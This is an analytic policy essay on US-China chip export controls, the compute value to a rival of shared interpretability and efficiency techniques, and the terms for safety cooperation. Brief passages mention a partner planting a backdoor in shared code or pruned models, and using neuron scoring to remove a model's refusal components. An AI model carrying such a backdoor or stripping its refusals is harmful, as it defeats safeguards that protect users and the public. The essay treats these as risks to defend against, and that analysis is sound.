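Chinese companies also rent foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A rule issued on 16 November restricts this access. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies from China and other restricted countries more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, according to the Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). They also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) attributes to the risk of diversion. Singh also reports a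 former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China.

Congress may tighten export controls further. As of early December, three bills were set to be added to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Eastland reports that the bills would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, require a way to track exported chips, and restrict chipmaking equipment.

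The efficiency gains are small next to the hardware China could lose if the rule cut off remote access. Suppose it removed all of China's remote compute, which the think tank expects to be a quarter of the total. To make up for the loss, China would need to get 1.33 times as much work from the compute it had left. A technique that affects 30% of that compute would have to make that part six times as efficient. The hypothetical cache method's factor of 1.064 would recover about a fifth of the loss, even if the saving held across all of China's compute. On a hypothetical fleet of a million chips, that factor is equivalent to adding 64,000 chips, fewer than the US approved for Alibaba alone.

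Scarcity still raises the value of a saving. A company that can buy chips will adopt a technique only if it costs less than the chips it replaces. A state that can't buy them has no such price to compare with, so it will accept more engineering work and more lost quality for the same saving. Its ordinary progress is also slower, so the same saving is worth more time. If it gets no better chips and only its algorithms improve, at the 2.5-fold rate measured for image classifiers, the design insight is worth 9 months instead of 7.6. The cache method is worth 24 days instead of 14, if running costs fall at that same rate. The share *f* can also differ between countries. Where domestic chips have slower memory than foreign ones, reading the cache takes up more of the running time, so a cache method affects more of the budget.

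But scarcity can also reduce what a rival gains from shared methods. A state short of chips has had years of reason to look for these savings, so it is more likely to have them already, as Huawei's early work on retrieval heads suggests. Which effect is stronger probably varies by technique, so an analyst would have to judge each one by looking at what the rival's engineers publish and ship.

The chip rules do little to stop a rival from finding design insights itself. On 750 chips, the licence threshold, each test model in the gated-attention study would take under seven hours to train, and all 20 or so variants would take less than a week. The threshold also becomes less restrictive whenever training needs less compute. If a design insight halves the compute needed, 750 chips can handle training that would previously have required 1,500.

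These measures restrict chips, remote use of chips, and the machines that make them, but not methods or code. The US tried to control model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The government never enforced the regulations that implemented the rule, and the November rule formally rescinds them. If the rescission covers every part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the controls on weights are no longer in force.

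### What happens to the sharer's lead

The estimate so far covers only the rival's gain. Whoever shares a technique usually already uses it, and a method that becomes public helps everyone who trains models.

Suppose a leading country has five times the rival's training compute and alone knows the design insight from the invented case, which makes its effective advantage tenfold. If training costs fall 3-fold a year, the rival could train the leader's present model on its own chips in about 25 months. If the leader shares the insight, its advantage falls to fivefold and the wait to about 18 months, a difference of the 7.6 months calculated earlier. If neither side had the insight and both received it on the same day, the wait would stay at about 18 months, although both would be training better models.

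Pilz and colleagues name these two results. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys more performance, so those with the most compute also advance. In their model, large investors therefore reach new capabilities first and stay ahead as others reach the capabilities those investors had earlier. They assume that everyone spends a constant amount, has the same access to efficiency improvements, and can use only the models they train themselves. They note that real leaders hold proprietary improvements and have raised their spending faster than others, which makes the lead larger than the model predicts. Sharing an unpublished technique brings real conditions closer to the equal access they assume.

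How much the access effect matters depends on what the rival wants to do. If a dangerous capability appears only above some amount of training compute, a twofold training saving puts it within reach of a rival that has at least half that amount, while a 1.064-fold saving helps only a rival that already has at least 94% of it. Some tasks have a ceiling, and once the leader's model is as good at such a task as anyone needs, further savings help only those who are behind. In zero-sum contests, such as trading or litigation, Pilz and colleagues expect a small lead to remain valuable, so losing part of it hurts the leader more.

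Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its reproduction by others the critical period. Governments can use it to prepare defences, for example by having the leading model find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that well-resourced actors such as authoritarian states can get much closer to the frontier than individuals can, which shortens the period. They also warn that defence may not work at all in areas such as biological weapons. Sharing a training technique shortens the critical period by the number of months the formula gives, which is five to eight for a halving of training costs. The cache method would let the rival run about 6% more copies of a model it already has, so it doesn't bring reproduction forward in the same way.

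## Deciding what to share with a rival and on what terms

The main reason to share interpretability work with a rival is safety. A model that deceives its users or helps criminals can do damage in other countries, so a state may want its rival to inspect its own models well. But the same work may save the rival compute.

| Option | Safety benefit it keeps | Efficiency knowledge it passes on |
|---|---|---|
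| Publish openly | All of it, since anyone can use, check and correct the result | All of it, to everyone, permanently |
| Share tools but no findings | The rival can inspect its own models | The means to make similar findings on any model whose weights it holds |
| Share findings through a closed channel | The rival can look for a specific danger, but outsiders can't check the finding | Everything in the finding, but only to the rival |
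| Work jointly on an open model | Both sides learn which methods work and can agree on how to use them | Methods and skills, but no facts about closed models |
| Withhold | Only the holder's own models become safer | None, until the rival finds the result itself |

It is hard to share tools without also giving away findings, because an engineer with ablation software and an open model can score the importance of every attention head for a few dollars. Withholding the findings therefore protects only those about closed models and those that cost more to reproduce, such as design ideas.

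There is a Cold War precedent for sharing a safety tool with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation, in the early 1960s. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Ablation software is harder to share safely, because the scores that help a researcher trace a dangerous behaviour also help an engineer prune the model.

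Sharing a result with a rival through a closed channel keeps it from third parties but doesn't limit what the rival gains. This suits a finding whose danger is misuse by criminals. For example, Hatefi and colleagues made a small model less toxic by scoring its neurons and removing 100 of them. Criminals could presumably use the same kind of scoring to find and remove the neurons that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

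When rivals study an open model together, both already have the weights, so neither has to expose a model of its own. Little of what they learn about one model applies to another. Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the retrieval heads of different model families, so a Chinese team would learn almost nothing from joint work on Llama about which heads matter in a closed American model. But this limits the safety benefit, since the joint team doesn't learn whether anyone's closed model is safe.

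Withholding a method works only until the rival discovers it independently. Alibaba's experiments with the gate, for example, were cheap enough for many laboratories to run. A country that withholds its methods may also get fewer designs like that gate in return.

### The argument over publishing

Safety researchers have argued since 2023 about whether publishing interpretability work does more harm than good, partly because Hungry Hungry Hippos drew on the discovery of induction heads. Later results are relevant to each of the main claims in that debate.

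The argument for caution is that understanding a system better makes it easier to improve. A tool that could reliably catch a deceptive model would probably also help engineers build a stronger one. On this view, interpretability produced no capability gains before 2023 only because it was still too weak to be useful for anything. Some who hold this view propose circulating risky work to a few trusted groups first and publishing the rest widely. They add that a few publications probably cause most of the harm, so a run of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

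So far, deeper understanding of models hasn't brought larger compute savings. The most useful findings for efficiency have been shallow, such as which heads look back at repeated text. Wang and colleagues mapped the names circuit in GPT-2 small in much more detail, but nobody has used it to make a model cheaper. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used it for a purpose closer to safety, detecting damage that perplexity had ranked wrongly. In Saha Roy's experiment, a student model became easier to audit without becoming detectably better at its task.

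This evidence doesn't refute the prediction, which was about tools much better than today's. It also comes from published work, mostly on small models, and a leading laboratory doesn't have to disclose what its interpretability team contributed to its next model.

Others reply that there is less to fear because making a model interpretable usually makes it less capable. This trade-off applies only to models that developers build to be interpretable. The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained are strong evidence for it, since they need far more compute than dense models of similar ability. Cache methods such as RazorAttention and DuoAttention avoid the trade-off because they use a property of ordinary models and leave the weights unchanged.

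People who make this reply also point out that interpretability may not be the most important case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, had a far larger effect on the industry. Bucknall and colleagues use it as their example of a safety technique that improves performance. They argue that it may be better not to do work that is too risky to publish.

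A third group thinks secrecy would do more harm than good. They argue that interpretability is a hard problem and the field is small, so it needs academics and other outsiders, including some who mainly want better models. They also say a rule of doing no harm would paralyse newcomers, whose first projects are very unlikely to produce a dangerous advance. They think it matters more which projects researchers choose and whether the field rewards understanding over higher scores.

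The record since 2023 mostly supports this view, because many of the corrections depended on publication. Zhang and Wang could measure how badly attribution patching misjudges important heads because the method was public. Comparing Hatefi and colleagues' results with Sheth and colleagues' suggested that one team's Wanda baseline was too weak. Peng and colleagues found that the gate's advantage disappeared in a longer training run. Without these checks, safety researchers and engineers would be using worse methods.

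Secrecy would probably have protected little compute, too. The hypothetical cache method in the previous section was worth about two weeks to a rival, even with more generous assumptions than most published results would justify. Published results may be a biased sample, since companies may publish what they consider harmless and keep the rest. But that can't fully explain the small figure, because Alibaba published a gate that it also uses in its own products.

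The hope that the field would value understanding over performance has held up less well. By 2025, Sharkey and colleagues were listing faster models among the field's goals.

The most cautious proposal is a closed community whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use the results to improve capabilities. Such a community might have prevented RazorAttention, which Huawei's engineers based on published work about induction heads.

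But the promise would bind only those who make it, and some of the best work on attention now comes from Alibaba, Huawei and Chinese universities. A closed community that left them out would lose their contributions, and even if it included them, it would have trouble enforcing the promise. Supporters concede that the idea would take far more coordination than the field has.

The evidence best supports circulating risky work to a few groups first, provided the reviewers know what to look for. Design insights can save a rival far more compute than cache methods can, so reviewers should spend their time on ideas that change how developers train the next model. They don't need to review findings like a list of attention heads to prune in Llama.

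### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers from Oxford and other institutions, ask which kinds of safety research rival states could do together. They consider four risks:

1. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
2. It could help the rival more than oneself.
3. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies.
4. It could give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared code.

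They rate four areas of research on each risk. The ratings are their judgement and don't rest on measurements.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes information | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
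| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about a system, such as how much compute a training run used. Bucknall and colleagues rate it low-risk because it mostly confirms what a developer has already declared, and the partners can limit the checks to facts they all know. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly surveillance aircraft overhead, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks or standards for reporting incidents, mostly record existing knowledge.

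A partner can repurpose infrastructure because it has many uses. Evaluations often involve techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and these can end up in products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps in evaluations, and some developers now include it in the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

Interpretability isn't one of the four areas. The nearest is infrastructure, where Bucknall and colleagues cite NNsight, software that gives researchers access to the internals of open models. They also warn that verification becomes riskier when it uncovers new properties of a model. Interpretability carries this risk because its purpose is to discover things about a model that even the developer doesn't know.

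The efficiency techniques carry each risk to a different degree:

Sharing methods for pruning by head scores or copying circuits carries little risk of advancing the frontier, because ordinary compression or training on public data works about as well. Cache budgets make long inputs cheaper to process for everyone but don't give a model new abilities. Only a design idea could advance the frontier much, and the gate's measured benefit is small.

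Sharing an unpublished technique could help the rival more than it helps the state that shares it, especially if the rival is short of chips. Published techniques don't carry this risk, since both sides already have them. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared infrastructure limits the danger, because a partner's misuse would be easier to detect on a common system. Methods lack that safeguard, because a rival can use them unobserved on its own systems.

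The most sensitive information is usually the closed model itself, and a map of its circuits can reveal design choices, such as a new kind of gate. The examples that researchers use can also be sensitive. To find the attention heads behind a model's skill at cyberattacks, for instance, they would need inputs that bring out that skill, and sharing those inputs would pass on some of the expertise.

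Shared code could contain a backdoor, and so could a pruned copy of an open model, where it would be harder to detect. Pruning accidentally reversed the names circuit in GPT-2 small, and a hostile engineer could try to plant a similar reversal in a behaviour that the recipient doesn't test.

Bucknall and colleagues compare risks and leave the benefits for later work, so their ratings can't show that verification would do more for safety than interpretability. A government that follows the ratings alone might choose low-risk projects that achieve little.

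### Terms that lower the risks

Most of these risks depend on how the two sides share the work, so a laboratory could go through a result in this order:

1. Check whether the rival already has it. If it is public or the rival has an equal method, sharing costs nothing in compute.
2. Sort it. A general design idea needs the closest review, while a finding about an open model needs very little.
3. Have an engineer who compresses models for a living estimate the saving over the best public method. Safety researchers may not recognize a useful efficiency trick.
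4. Write down what the rival could do for safety with the result. If it could do the same with less, share less.
5. Hand over methods and calibration examples instead of pruned models. The recipient can then rerun the search, which takes little compute, and doesn't have to trust the sender's copy.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. This should work equally well for ablation software.

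Some interpretability work might also be used for verification. Suppose two developers agree that their compressed models must still refuse certain requests and must keep the components behind those refusals. Each developer would run the agreed test on its own model and report only whether it passed, so neither would see the other's circuits. The fixed test would serve the same purpose as the certified sensor in the Open Skies Treaty.

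The agreement would need a reliable map of the components behind refusal in large models, and a way to prove that the developer ran the test honestly on the model it actually sells. Neither exists yet. Bucknall and colleagues include audits with results that outsiders can verify in their list of subjects for joint research. Until both exist, the agreement would depend on trust between the two developers.

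### What the United States and China are discussing

Official talks have started but are at a much earlier stage than any of this. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. The following week, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

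The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

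Model testing is the agenda item closest to technical tools. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned keeping human judgement in command and the direct channel for serious incidents, but not interpretability.

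Even model testing may be mainly an American priority. In its public summary, China said the dialogue would cover the technology's risks and benefits but didn't list testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments hadn't announced a separate date for the next round, who would staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

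Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols the safest category of cooperation and evaluations riskier. An exchange of best practices on testing could count as a shared protocol, but it would move into evaluations if the two sides exchanged the test methods themselves. The incident channel is clearly a shared protocol. They also suggest cooperating on a common definition of an AI incident, which the new channel doesn't publicly have.

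Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a more general version, in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. Monitoring compliance is a problem for verification research, and compression methods are irrelevant to it.

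The rivalry continued during the talks. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on remote access to chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the Treasury, which leads the dialogue, also helped tighten the controls. Weeks before the September summit, the administration had accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by distilling American models and threatened sanctions, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

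The dispute over distillation probably matters more for compute than anything interpretability researchers could share. Distillation needs only a model's answers and, on present evidence, works far more broadly than copying circuits.

Joint interpretability work is more likely to begin in unofficial "Track Two" talks, where think tanks and universities bring together experts from both countries. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who took part in several over the summer, told KPBS that people there can speak more candidly because they don't have to reach a public consensus. Governments also use these talks to test ideas before they negotiate. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, says years of such talks made possible the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
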